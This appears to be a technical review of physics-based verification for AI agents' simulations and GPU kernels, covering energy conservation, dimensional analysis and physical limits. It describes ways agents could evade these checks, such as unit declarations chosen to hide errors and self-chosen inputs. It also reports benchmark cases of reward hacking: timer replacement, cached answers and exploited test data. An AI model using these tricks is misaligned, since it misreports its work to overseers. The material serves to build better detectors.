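### What symplectic integrators change

Semi-implicit Euler, a small change to Euler's method, removes the steady growth by updating the velocity first and then using the new velocity to update the position. It is the simplest symplectic integrator, a type of method that preserves a geometric property of frictionless motion. For a single oscillator, that property is area. If we plot many starting states as a patch on a graph of position against velocity, the patch changes shape over time but keeps its area. Explicit Euler multiplies the patch's area by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step.

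For the oscillator, semi-implicit Euler exactly conserves ½v² + ½ω²x² − ½ω²Δt·xv, which is the true energy plus a small correction. The true energy therefore rises and falls within each swing but doesn't drift. Implicit Euler, a third variant, uses the new values in both update equations and divides the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step.

| Integrator | Energy after 100 steps with ωΔt = 0.1 |
|---|---|
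| Explicit Euler | 2.7 times the initial value |
| Semi-implicit Euler | Within about 5% of the initial value |
| Implicit Euler | 0.37 times the initial value |

Implicit Euler allows a different exploit. An agent asked to design a damper that stops a machine from vibrating could use this integrator to make an ineffective design appear to work, because the integrator removes 63% of the vibration energy in 100 steps even without a damper. An energy check should therefore flag unexplained losses as well as unexplained gains.

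With a symplectic integrator, a checker can treat a long-term trend in energy as a sign of error and ignore the small variation within each swing. But semi-implicit Euler becomes unstable when ωΔt exceeds 2, and symplectic methods generally lose their good long-term behaviour if the time step keeps changing or bodies collide. The motion can also be inaccurate even when energy is conserved, since the simulated weight can swing at slightly the wrong frequency forever.

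### Energy budgets with motors, friction and heat

Most machines should not conserve mechanical energy, the energy of motion and position. Motors add it, and friction turns it into heat. For a machine with motors and simple friction at its joints, the budget is

rate of change of mechanical energy = motor power − friction losses

Suppose a motor turns a robot's joint with a torque of 2 newton-metres at 3 radians per second, supplying 6 watts. If friction resists with a torque of 0.5 newton-metres for each radian per second, it removes 0.5 × 3² = 4.5 watts. The mechanical energy should rise at 1.5 watts. If it rises at 2.5 watts in the simulation, the extra 1 watt has no source.

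*Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization* (2026) uses an energy budget without a friction term to train robot controllers. The simulated robot's energy must change by exactly the amount the motors supply, so that the controller cannot exploit integration errors.

*LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) applies a power balance check to models that AI agents built in Modelica, a language for describing machines and circuits. The power entering a model must equal the power leaving it plus losses and the rate of change of stored energy. For two tasks, the check covers only a part that converts electrical power to mechanical power without storing or losing energy, so power in must equal power out. The researchers added this check after the agents had delivered their models, so the agents could not have tailored the models to it.

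Some physical laws fix only the direction in which a quantity can change. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) describes an agent system whose simulations include a mixture separating into two materials. Its checker requires the total amount of each material to stay constant to within one part in 100,000. It also requires the free energy, which drives the separation, to fall over the run, with any brief rise small enough to be rounding error.

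These budgets can expose an error only if someone calculates each term separately. If an agent sets the heat loss to whatever closes the balance, the balance will close even if other terms are wrong. A checker can instead calculate the loss from the stated friction law, or at least reject a negative loss, since friction never returns energy to a machine.

### Recovering conserved quantities from trajectories

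All these checks assume that someone has written down the formula for the energy. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) recovers such formulas from a simulator's output. It focuses mainly on two simulators that researchers use to train agents by trial and reward. Acrobot is a two-link pendulum with a motor at the joint between the links. Reacher is a two-joint arm that has to touch a target.

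The method searches for a combination of the state variables that stays constant as the system moves. Take an oscillator with ω = 2 that starts at x = 1 with v = 0. A quarter of a period later, x = 0 and v = −2. x² has fallen by 1 and v² has risen by 4, so 4x² + v², which is twice the energy per kilogram, has not changed. The product xv also has the same value at both moments, zero, but it is −1 halfway between them, so comparing other moments rules it out.

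Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael search for a conserved quantity in Acrobot using 84 products of up to three variables. They calculate how each product changes between moments in many runs, then find the combination that changes least. Acrobot represents each angle by its sine and cosine, so sin²θ + cos²θ is always 1, whatever the physics. Fourteen independent combinations are constant for this reason alone, and they remove these algebraically before searching. They accept the best remaining combination only if it varies less than a tenth as much as the next best. Otherwise, they report no conserved quantity.

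With small time steps and no measurement noise, the result matches Acrobot's true energy almost exactly. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also recovered a power balance from a version of Acrobot with a motor running and friction in the joints. They found a clear balance in 14 of 15 settings, and the friction coefficients it implied were correct to within 0.33%. This required averaging the motor and friction power at the start and end of each time step. When they used only the power at the start, they found a clear balance in 2 settings, and the friction coefficients were off by up to 96%. Someone who checks an energy budget using only the starting power could easily mistake their own calculation error for a fault in a valid simulation.

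### Finding planted faults in a simulator

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael then planted 15 faults, one at a time, in their own versions of Acrobot and Reacher. They chose faults that a real simulator could plausibly contain.

| Kind of fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong constant | 7 | A link's mass set to 1.3 instead of 1.0 |
| Wrong equations | 2 | A missing term in the equations of motion |
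| Wrong numerical method | 2 | Explicit Euler instead of a more accurate integrator |
| Wrong output | 4 | A sine and a cosine swapped |

The diagnosis has two stages, screening and attribution. Screening evaluates trusted invariants, such as the energy formula and sin²θ + cos²θ = 1, on the suspect simulator and compares the residuals with those of a healthy simulator. Attribution recovers the quantity that the suspect simulator actually conserves, then tests whether changing a single constant in the trusted formula would explain it.

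Without noise, screening found all 15 faults and identified the right broken rule each time, with no false alarms on two healthy simulators. It also raised no false alarms in 500 further comparisons of healthy simulators for each of the two systems. Attribution identified the right constant for all seven faults caused by a wrong constant. Of the other eight, it correctly found that no single constant could explain seven, and the last involved no constant that it could test.

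A simulator with the wrong mass still conserves energy if the energy formula uses the same wrong mass. Screening caught the fault because its trusted formula used the correct mass. In a design task, an agent that set a false mass and calculated the energy with its own code would report a constant value. The checker must therefore take the mass from the task description and compute the energy itself.

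General statistical tests that compared the two simulators' outputs without using any physics found only 10 to 12 of the 15 faults when the runs started from different states. They also flagged a fault-free Acrobot because its starting state differed. A test that compared matched runs step by step found all 15 faults but could not identify which rule was broken. An ordinary statistical test identified the right rule for 14 faults when it was applied to the residuals of the trusted invariants instead of the raw output. The trusted list of physical rules therefore matters more than the algebra that Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael built around it.

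Good training results are poor evidence of correct physics. In one experiment, a bonus based on the energy of Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, helped agents learn to swing it up faster. Energy formulas recovered from simulators with one link up to twice its correct weight helped about as much as the correct formula.

These faults were all planted, and none came from an agent trying to raise its score. To look for faults that nobody had planted, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared 350 pairs of published simulator versions across 11 environments. They found no change in the physics, but they did find an accidental bug in Reacher, which reports the arm's angles and the fingertip's position from slightly different moments. The mismatch is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, too small to affect results.

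### Where recovery fails

Noise impairs attribution far more than screening. Screening still found 12 of the 15 faults at a noise level of 10⁻³, but even at 10⁻⁵ attribution identified only the two wrong constants in Reacher, which it can find without a conserved quantity. The method therefore suits simulators, whose output is nearly noise-free, better than measurements from real machines.

A coarse time step can also hide the signal. Acrobot's standard version uses steps of 0.2 seconds, and its energy drifts by about 0.4% over 100 seconds even when nothing is wrong. Because of this drift, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael could not detect even a 30% error in a link's mass from the energy. With steps of 0.05 seconds, they could detect an error of 0.1%.

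Repeating a run with smaller steps also helps to show whether a drift in energy comes from the integrator, in which case it should vanish, or from the equations, in which case it should remain. With Acrobot's correct equations, the drift over 40 seconds fell from 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ as the step shrank from 0.2 to 0.01 seconds. An alternative version in the same software omits one term from the equations, and its drift stays near 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ however small the step.

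Comparing two simulators directly can mislead when the system is chaotic, because tiny differences grow rapidly. Two versions of a double pendulum on a cart differed only by rounding error after the first step, at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The difference then grew about tenfold every 32 steps, until it looked like a major change in the physics. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael therefore judge such pairs by the first step alone.

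The most serious gap for catching reward hacking is in systems that involve contact. The method found no conserved quantities in Hopper and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that run along the ground. This is correct, because their motors add energy, their joints lose it and the ground pushes on them. But several classic exploits got their energy from contact with the ground. For these systems, an engineer has to write the energy budget by hand, including the work done by every motor and contact force.

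### Invariants that neural networks learn

Other researchers use machine learning to find the conserved quantity. *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (2026) reviews the approaches, which include searching a library of formulas, training a neural network on pairs of related observations, and using the shape of the trajectories to count the conserved quantities.

A network can learn a quantity that is constant but meaningless. An output that is always 7, for example, passes any test of constancy. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) measured how well learned quantities tracked the true energy, using R², which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for none. A network trained without being matched to the true energy scored 0.71 for a projectile but less than 0.001 for a pendulum and for a weight on a spring. A network with the structure of an energy formula built in scored at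 least 0.9999 on all three. A check based on the first network could show perfect conservation even while the pendulum gained energy.

One safeguard is to run the search for a conserved quantity on a system where it should find none. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) does this with neural networks that predict a pendulum's motion. When the training data came from a pendulum with friction, which loses energy until it stops, the search found no conserved quantity among the formulas it tried.

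A search that finds no conservation law may have missed a real one. The method in *From Data to Laws* (2026) uses a strict filter against false laws and reported no laws for two chaotic systems, even with noisy data. The paper counts both results as successes, but one of the systems is a double pendulum, which conserves energy if it has no friction and no motor. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael recovered that conserved energy from Acrobot with its motor off. Unless the simulated double pendulum had friction or a motor, the filter rejected a real law.

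In *Learning Verifiable Mathematical Laws for Scientific Agents via Graph-Hamiltonian World Models*, Sunder has an agent learn the energy formula first and derive the motion from it. The formula is a sum of one term for each part of a system and one for each connection between parts. The agent can then check its planned actions for energy drift and check that they preserve area, as symplectic methods do. Sunder tested the approach on coupled oscillators and pendulums. However, motion derived from an energy formula conserves that energy even if the formula is wrong, so drift would reveal an error in the integrator or the plan. To test the formula itself, the agent has to compare its predictions with data from the real system.

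## Dimensional consistency checks

A dimensional check can work on a formula or a program before anything has run, because it depends only on what kind of quantity each symbol stands for, whereas most conservation checks need a finished run.

A quantity's dimension is the kind of quantity it is, such as length or speed. A unit is a scale for measuring it, such as the metre or the foot. Habera and Zilian (2026), in *Automated Dimensional Analysis for PDEs*, write each dimension as a vector of exponents, one for each of the seven base dimensions in the International System of Units. Mechanics needs only mass, length and time, so three exponents, in that order, are enough. Speed is length divided by time, so its vector is (0, 1, −1). Force is mass times acceleration, which gives (1, 1, −2). A pure number has the vector (0, 0, 0).

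The rules are short:

- Adding, subtracting or comparing two quantities requires equal vectors.
- Multiplying quantities adds their vectors, and dividing subtracts them.
- Raising a quantity to the power n multiplies its vector by n.

The exponents are whole numbers or simple fractions, so two vectors either match or don't. Unlike a mass balance, the check needs no tolerance.

### A program as a linear system

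These rules turn a whole program into a set of linear equations. Danish, Orchard and Rice (2024), in *Incremental units-of-measure verification*, built such a checker for Fortran, a language common in scientific computing, as part of a tool called CamFort. Their first example calculates the height of a thrown object, x = ½at² + v₀t + x₀. If square brackets stand for a dimension vector, the three terms must each match x:

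[½] + [a] + 2[t] = [x]

[v₀] + [t] = [x]

[x₀] = [x]

There are six unknown vectors and three equations, so three declarations determine the other three unknowns. CamFort suggests declaring a, v₀ and x. If the programmer declares them in m/s², m/s and m, the second equation makes t a time in seconds, the third makes x₀ a length, and the first makes ½ a pure number. A larger program produces more equations of the same kind, which CamFort solves exactly, one module at a time if necessary. If the equations have no solution, the program contains a dimensional error.

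A checker that infers units for bare numbers could miss some mistakes. Suppose a programmer calculates a distance using ½at² but wrongly declares a in m/s. The units still balance if the checker gives ½ the unit 1/s. Requiring bare numbers to be dimensionless would expose the mistake, but it would also flag legitimate code such as F = 9.81m, in which the programmer typed the acceleration due to gravity without a unit.

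### What the check catches in the drag formula

The drag on a car is F = ½ρv²CA, where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, A the frontal area and C the drag coefficient, a pure number that depends mostly on shape. The vectors on the right add up to

(1, −3, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, −1) + (0, 0, 0) + (0, 2, 0) = (1, 1, −2)

which is a force, as it should be. The table below applies some errors to a car with ρ = 1.2 kg/m³, v = 30 m/s, C = 0.3 and A = 2 m².

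| Formula | Result | Dimension vector | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 324 N | (1, 1, −2) | No |
| v³ instead of v² | 9,720 W | (1, 2, −3) | Yes |
| ½ left out | 648 N | (1, 1, −2) | No |
| Sign flipped | −324 N | (1, 1, −2) | No |
| C invented as 0.03 | 32.4 N | (1, 1, −2) | No |

With v³, the formula gives a power instead of a force. The two dimension vectors differ by exactly one factor of speed, which helps the engineer locate the error. The other three errors pass the check, although one doubles the drag, one makes the air push the car forwards, and one removes 90% of the drag.

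A dimensional check generally cannot detect a wrong sign, dimensionless factor or magnitude. In one real simulation, a speed was four times too high, an error the check would miss because the value still has the dimensions of speed. The check also misses a swap between different quantities with the same dimensions, such as torque and energy, which both have exponents (1, 2, −2) in mass, length and time.

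The Buckingham Pi theorem, a standard result from 1914, makes the limit precise. If n quantities describe a system and their vectors span r independent dimensions, any physically meaningful relation among them reduces to one among n − r dimensionless groups. Habera and Zilian work through the drag on a sphere, which involves the force, diameter D, speed, density and viscosity μ. Five quantities spanning three dimensions leave two groups. One is F/(ρv²D²), a form of the drag coefficient. The other is the Reynolds number, ρvD/μ, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity. A consistent formula for the drag therefore has the form

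F = ρv²D² × f(ρvD/μ)

and every function f passes the check. Almost everything hard about predicting drag is in f, which engineers get from experiments and simulations. An agent rewarded for low drag has the most to gain from inventing exactly this part.

### Where the check can run

| Where the check runs | What it examines | What someone must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or code analyser | Source code | Base units, and the units of some variables |
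| Equation analyser | Differential equations, before solving | A reference quantity with a unit for each field |
| Equation search | Candidate formulas | The units of each input and output |
| Marking of answers | The model's written answer | The expected unit |

In a language with unit types, the compiler checks dimensions each time it builds the program. F# is the best-known example. *Decidable By Construction* (Haynes, 2026) describes the design of another, in which the programmer declares kilograms, metres and seconds and attaches units to the inputs. The compiler then accepts F − ma but rejects F − mv. It can also infer that a mass times a velocity has units of kg·m/s.

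A unit type guarantees little about a number beyond its dimension. A companion paper, *Dimensional Type Systems and Deterministic Memory Management* (2026), lists the evidence a compiler needs for each property of a number. Declared units are enough to establish its dimension, but its range needs other evidence, such as explicit limits in the code, and its accuracy needs bounds on the rounding errors.

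Danish and colleagues put the unit declarations in comments instead, so that scientists can add them gradually to old programs. They report that formal unit checking remains rare in scientific computing, though many systems exist and scientists routinely check units by hand. They suspect that the work of adding declarations is the reason. An AI agent could do that work with little effort, but the check would then depend on declarations the agent wrote.

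Habera and Zilian check differential equations in a form that several simulation programs share. The expressions start without units, so the user supplies reference quantities, such as 1 volt for electric potential and 1 metre for length, and a program inserts them throughout the equation. Each spatial derivative divides by the reference length, so an equation that sets the second derivative of a potential equal to a source needs a source in volts per square metre. A source in volts per metre would fail the check before the solver started. Users must insert the time scale themselves because the underlying language has no time derivatives.

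In equation search, a program looks for a formula that fits data, and dimensions reduce the number of candidates. The longest formula in the benchmark used by *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) has 40 parts, and there are about 1.4 × 10³² ways to fill in that one structure with the available symbols. The paper's method can discard candidates whose units don't match. Fitting the data also catches some errors that the dimensional check misses, such as a drag formula without the ½, but a new design has no measurements to fit.

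### When the agent supplies the declarations

The check catches v³ in the drag formula only because C is a pure number. If the agent may declare the units of C, it can choose s/m, with the vector (0, −1, 1). The right-hand side then adds up to (1, 1, −2), and the wrong formula passes. An agent can hide any dimensional error in a product this way, because a new constant can have whatever units are missing. An agent could also declare every variable dimensionless, which would make any formula pass.

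Honest mistakes can pass the check in the same way. If a model misreads the task and then writes both the declarations and the code, the two may match and both be wrong. Song and colleagues saw a related effect when they used their equation checker to help models repair simulation files. When the checker compared the code with the model's own reading of the request, its feedback could carry errors from that reading into the code, and it helped less than asking the model to check itself. As the researchers corrected the reading, the checker became more helpful than self-checking.

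The obvious remedy is to take the units of the inputs, outputs and known constants from the task description. Small programs need few declarations, as the ballistics example shows, and the equations determine the remaining units. A reviewer can then check any new constant that has units, since an honest engineer should be able to explain where it comes from.

### How AI Buckingham checks declarations

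Cheng, Zhang and He (2026), in *AI Buckingham*, present an agent system that checks the declarations themselves. Given a description of a physical problem and a table of data, it searches for the dimensionless groups that best explain the data. A wrong dimension at the start would spoil everything after it, so the system reviews each one:

1. A language model reads the description, identifies the quantities and proposes a dimension vector for each.
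2. A search retrieves up to three entries per quantity from a library of 247 physical quantities. The search query leaves out the proposed vector.
3. A second model call compares each proposal with the retrieved entries and marks it as passed, in conflict or uncertain. Code then compares the confirmed or corrected exponents with the entries that the reviewer cited.
4. Proposals that fail go back to the first model for revision.
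5. Once the vectors pass, a symbolic algebra program calculates the possible dimensionless groups.

The system therefore tests a model's statements about the inputs and does not test simulation output. The reviewer is a language model, GPT-5 mini, and may rely on its own reasoning instead of a library entry.

Cheng and colleagues tested the procedure on ten physical problems, each with an original description and a harder version that described one quantity without naming it. Each of three models attempted every version ten times, for 600 trials, with one revision allowed. A trial succeeded if the quantities and exponents matched the reference, the result passed the review, and the system could construct the groups.

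| Model proposing the dimensions | Success before revision | Success after revision | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.5% | 89.0% | 52.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.0% | 97.0% | 15.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.5% | 98.5% | 2.0 |

The weakest model improved the most, and the strongest had little room to improve. All three are small models that others have long since surpassed, so a current frontier model would probably gain even less on problems like these. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the library and how much came from having a second attempt.

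The errors were honest mistakes, such as GPT-4o mini giving a temperature difference the dimension of time. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini both got the dimensions of the integral of squared velocity over a distance wrong, either omitting the length that integration adds or inserting a mass. GPT-5 mini read η as magnetic diffusivity instead of electrical resistivity, and the retrieved definitions helped correct the error.

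The checker also raised false alarms. In a problem about rough surfaces, every initial assignment was correct, but six of the 60 trials failed because of the reviewer's corrections and the entries it cited. These six are among the 31 trials that failed after revision.

### Unit errors in written answers

Nobody seems to have published a detection rate for unit errors in scientific code written by AI models. The closest measurements are for written answers to physics questions.

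In *A Verifier-Guided Explainable Reasoning Framework*, Vo, Le and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model and tested it on 274 physics questions. It scored 89% for using the right units, but only 40% of its answers were correct, even after a separate solver had fixed some of them. At least 49 of every 100 answers therefore had the right units and the wrong value. A check on units alone would have accepted about four fifths of the wrong answers, and no more than 45% of the answers that passed would have been correct, compared with 40% of all answers. The model did worst on answers in scientific notation, where only 6% were correct and where a wrong power of ten would leave the units unchanged.

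A test can also require the model to show its unit check, as *SciIF* (Su, Wu et al., 2026) does for university-level science problems. GPT-5.1, the best of 15 models, met the requirement in 45.8% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.2 did so in 38.3%. These figures measure how well models document their work. An answer with the right number fails if it lacks the unit or the one-line check, so using this test to judge correctness would cause many false alarms.

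Giving partial credit for dimensional consistency may not help in training. *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) compared a reward for correct answers alone with one that added credit for formatting, consistent dimensions, well-formed symbols and obeying conservation laws. The simple reward gave better results on three of four benchmarks and tied on the fourth. Yang attributes this to the extra credit mostly changing the ranking among wrong answers. The comparison tested all four additions together, so it doesn't show how much the credit for consistent dimensions contributed.

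### Simulations without units

Many simulations contain no dimensions to check, because engineers often divide every quantity by a typical value to keep the numbers near 1 and make results easier to compare. For the car, they might divide speeds by 30 m/s and forces by 324 N. The drag formula becomes F* = v*², where the stars mark the scaled quantities. Every dimension vector is then (0, 0, 0), so the incorrect formula F* = v*³ also passes the check. Comparing the two formulas at 30 m/s doesn't reveal the error either, because both give 1. At 60 m/s, the correct formula gives 4 and the incorrect one gives 8.

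Habera and Zilian's program also produces scaled equations, because solvers handle them better, but it works out the units first. An agent that writes scaled equations from the start skips the step where the units could be checked. The task's owner can restore part of the check by asking for the original equations and the scales, then repeating the scaling independently.

Dimensional checks can also miss errors when programs exchange numbers without units. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because ground software produced values in pound-force seconds and the navigation system used them as if they were in newton-seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, but the two units have the same dimension, so comparing exponents would not have exposed the mismatch. Each program could also have been consistent on its own. Catching such an error requires passing the units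 along with the values and having the receiving program convert or reject any values in the wrong unit.

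## Physical limits on what a result can claim

A formula with the right units can still produce a number that no real device could reach. Limit checks test for such numbers. They often need only the claimed figure and a few facts from the task description, so they can be used even when the agent submits no record of its simulation.

A mass balance fails whether mass appears or disappears, but a limit check catches errors in only one direction. For a reported value x and a physical upper limit L, the residual is x − L when x exceeds L and zero otherwise. A value just under the limit gets the same zero residual as a modest one.

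| Kind of limit | Example | Impossible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity | Absolute temperature is above zero | Air at −5 kelvin |
| Fraction | Between 0% and 100% of the fuel burns | 104% burned |
| Efficiency | A heat engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin turns at most 50% of its heat into work | 55% |
| Minimum energy | Lifting 1,000 kg by 10 metres takes at least 98 kilojoules | A hoist that uses 80 kilojoules |
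| Minimum time | A car with a top speed of 30 m/s needs at least 100 seconds for 3 km | 90 seconds |

Each limit holds only under certain conditions. With a counterweight, for example, the hoist's motor can use less than 98 kilojoules. A heat pump can deliver 3 kW of heat for 1 kW of electricity because it brings heat in from outside, so a rule that output never exceeds electrical input would wrongly reject this result. Positivity checks also need a small tolerance, because some accurate solvers produce slightly negative values near a sharp front.

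### The Betz limit

The Betz limit caps the power a wind turbine can take from the wind. Air of density ρ moving at speed v carries a power of ½ρAv³ through an area A. At an air density of 1.225 kg/m³, a 10 m/s wind carries 61.3 kW through the area of a 100 m² open rotor.

The rotor cannot extract all of this power, because air that lost all its kinetic energy would stop and block the air behind it. In the standard theory, air passes through the rotor at the average of its speed far upstream, v, and its speed far downstream, w. The mass flow is therefore ρA(v + w)/2, and each kilogram loses ½(v² − w²) of energy. Slowing the air more extracts more energy per kilogram but reduces the mass flow.

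| Downstream speed | Mass flow | Energy per kilogram | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 613 kg/s | 50.0 J | 30.6 kW |
| 3.3 m/s | 817 kg/s | 44.4 J | 36.3 kW |
| 5 m/s | 919 kg/s | 37.5 J | 34.5 kW |
| 10 m/s | 1,225 kg/s | 0 J | 0 kW |

The power is highest when w is a third of v. The rotor then extracts 16/27 of the wind's power, or 59.3%, which is 36.3 kW here. The calculation does not depend on the shape of the blades, so the limit applies to any open rotor an agent might design.

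The check flags an agent's claim of 40 kW but passes a claim of 36 kW, which is hardly more believable. Good modern turbines extract about 45–50% of the wind's power, or 28 to 31 kW in this case. An engineer could ask for a review of anything above 31 kW, but that threshold would come from experience rather than physics, and it would also flag a real improvement.

A duct that widens behind the rotor draws more air through the rotor. A ducted rotor can therefore exceed the power limit calculated from the rotor's area, so a reported output of 40 kW could be genuine. The checker has to confirm that the rotor has no duct before it applies the limit.

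The limit is also sensitive to wind speed, because power grows with the cube of speed. At 10.4 m/s the limit rises to 40.8 kW, so an agent that chose its own wind speed could make the 40 kW claim pass by raising the speed 4%. An honest claim can also fail if the limit is calculated from the average speed. If the wind blows at 5 m/s half the time and 15 m/s the other half, its average speed is 10 m/s, but the limit on average power is 63.5 kW.

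### The shortest possible time for a GPU program

The best-documented use of physical limits with AI agents is in writing code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. The agents write kernels, small programs that each carry out a calculation such as multiplying matrices, and they score higher when their kernels run faster.

A kernel has to move data to and from the chip's memory and do arithmetic on it. The two can overlap, so the running time is at least the longer of the two:

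T ≥ max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes ÷ peak bytes per second)

NVIDIA's B200 GPU can move at most 8 terabytes per second to or from memory, so a kernel that has to move 8 gigabytes needs at least 1 millisecond. Engineers call this limit the roofline bound. If an agent reports 0.2 milliseconds, the kernel would have had to move the data at 40 terabytes per second, so either it did not move all the data or the timing was wrong.

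The peak rates used to calculate a bound have to match the memory that holds the data. Chips keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories. Eight gigabytes is far too much for a cache, but eight megabytes could still be there from an earlier run, and reading them would then take less than the minimum time calculated from the main memory's speed. *KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark of agents that tune code for changing hardware, calculates its bound from the speed of whichever cache level holds the data.

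A speedup over existing software is a poor substitute for a physical bound. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that stored a kernel's answers and returned them on later runs, with reported speedups that sometimes exceeded 1,000 times. It also reports a speedup of 1,101 times that the researchers consider genuine, for a kernel that picks the 2,048 highest-scoring entries from a list. The reference program computed every score even when the list had fewer than 2,048 entries. The new kernel skips the scoring in that case, because it has to return every entry anyway. Both speedups look implausible, and only a comparison with the work the hardware must do could show whether either is impossible.

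### What SOL-ExecBench flagged

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built a benchmark around such bounds, which they call "speed of light" times. It contains 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models. A program called SOLAR calculates each bound in three steps:

1. It runs a reference program written in PyTorch, a common AI library, and records every operation and the size of its data.
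2. It rewrites each operation as a formula, from which it can count the arithmetic and the bytes. For an unfamiliar operation, a language model writes the conversion, and SOLAR tests it against the original.
3. It divides the totals by the GPU's peak rates and takes the longer time.

One problem, from the Jamba model, requires moving about 126 megabytes of data, which takes at least 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes longer, at least 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the lower bound on the runtime.

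A kernel's score depends on its time T, the bound T_min and the time T_base of an already optimised baseline:

score = (T_base − T_min) ÷ ((T − T_min) + (T_base − T_min))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. If the bound is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67.

Lin and colleagues ran a team of AI agents on every problem to produce the baselines. They flagged and rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5%.

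| Exploit | Flagged | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating in a less precise number format, then converting the answer back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Putting work in a queue that the timer does not record | 100 | 2.5% |
| Storing the answer during the correctness test and returning it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
| Rarer tricks | 29 | 0.7% |

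Lin and colleagues attribute all 589 flags to two defences other than the physical bound. One is a set of checks made while the kernel runs, such as whether the timing functions are still the originals, and the other is a language model that reads the code. A time below the bound also triggers a review of both the kernel and the bound, but they don't report how often that happened. The 14.5% therefore doesn't measure how well a physical limit detects gaming.

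The bound could have caught some of these exploits, depending on the kernel. Suppose a kernel has to read 4 gigabytes and write 4 gigabytes, which takes at least 1 millisecond on a B200. An agent that stores the answer and copies it into place on every run moves the same amount of data, so it cannot beat the bound and the check misses it. If the kernel requires a lot of arithmetic, copying the answer can be much faster than the bound, and the check catches it. An agent that controls the clock can evade the check on any kernel by reporting a plausible time.

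### Gaming that stays within the limit

In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) used the bound as a separate detector. They gave three older OpenAI models 59 kernel problems, with 40 attempts at each, and tried several ways of organising the agent. The detector rejected any kernel whose runtime was more than 10% below the bound. They calculated the bound for 16-bit arithmetic so that agents could use this faster format without triggering the detector. A language model also reviewed the code, and a third check looked for submissions that only called PyTorch's existing routines.

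The bound detector rarely fired. Hari and colleagues conclude that most gaming attempts were too slow to beat the physical limit. The three checks together excluded between 7 and 314 attempts per setup. In one setup with GPT-5.2, they reduced the average speedup over PyTorch from 5.34 times to 2.85 times.

Agents could cheat within the limit because even good kernels were well short of it. The fastest accepted kernels from all the setups were on average 3.91 times as fast as PyTorch, while the limit allowed 7.46 times. An agent could therefore skip work and cut a typical kernel's running time almost in half without triggering the detector. Some kernels left out a required step, and others calculated only part of the output and filled the rest with zeros.

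A cruder trick is more likely to break the physical bound. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a kernel by GPT-5.5 that was meant to replace negative numbers with zero. The test data contained no negative numbers, so the kernel returned its input unchanged and recorded a speedup of 374 times. A correct kernel has to read and write every number, and PyTorch's version of such a simple operation usually runs fairly close to the memory bandwidth limit, so a 374-fold speedup would almost certainly break the bound. The researchers added hidden tests, including one with the signs of the inputs reversed. Those tests would also catch the same trick in a kernel slow enough to satisfy the bound.

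### Honest results beyond the bound

*Omokage* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2026) found that current agents often beat a roofline bound legitimately. In the study, 28 models wrote GPU kernels for 30 standard calculations on NVIDIA's B300, with no budget limit. The bounds assumed that a kernel used the original algorithm and number format. Gemini 4 Neon's working kernels averaged 2.0 times the speed the bound allowed, and Claude Opus 5.5's averaged 1.6 times.

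The researchers inspected every solution that beat the bound. In the final round they accepted 118 of them, of three kinds.

**Lower precision (66 solutions).** Multiplying two matrices of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers takes about 2 trillion operations. The B300's ordinary units do 75 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so the lower bound on runtime is 27 milliseconds. Its tensor cores, which are specialised for matrices, do up to 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which reduces the bound to 0.9 milliseconds. Many of the agents' kernels split each 32-bit number into smaller parts, multiplied the parts on the tensor cores and combined the results, which kept the required accuracy.

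Thirty-seven solutions moved less data than the bound assumed. These kernels update every point of a grid over many time steps, and the bound assumed that each step reads the grid from main memory and writes it back. The agents kept parts of the grid on the chip for several steps at a time, and the best result reached 12 times the bound.

Fifteen solutions used a different algorithm. In one task, the original program takes 239 time steps and solves many equations at each one. Several agents derived the combined effect of all the steps and applied it as a single transformation. In another task, Neon used a similar idea to reach 201 times the bound.

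In an earlier round, Zhang, Wu and colleagues had also recorded two cases as reward hacking. In one, the task was to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network. The random test data gave each point about 25 connections of length zero, enough to link the whole network, so every distance was zero. Four models exploited this, and their solutions were 24 to 78 times above the bound.

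The other task was to solve a large set of linear equations with a general method. The test matrices had unusually large numbers on the diagonal, which allows a much faster method based on repeated approximation. Five models used it and reached up to 54 times the bound. This case is less clear-cut because the task description mentioned the property, and a human engineer might well have made the same choice. The researchers objected that the faster method slows down or fails on other matrices.

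The repairs to both tasks changed the inputs and left the bound alone. Test data must now resemble data from real applications, and it must not guarantee that a shortcut will work. The network task now uses measured delays between computers on the internet, and the equations use a general matrix. When all the agents tried again, only one solution across both tasks beat the bound, by using lower-precision arithmetic.

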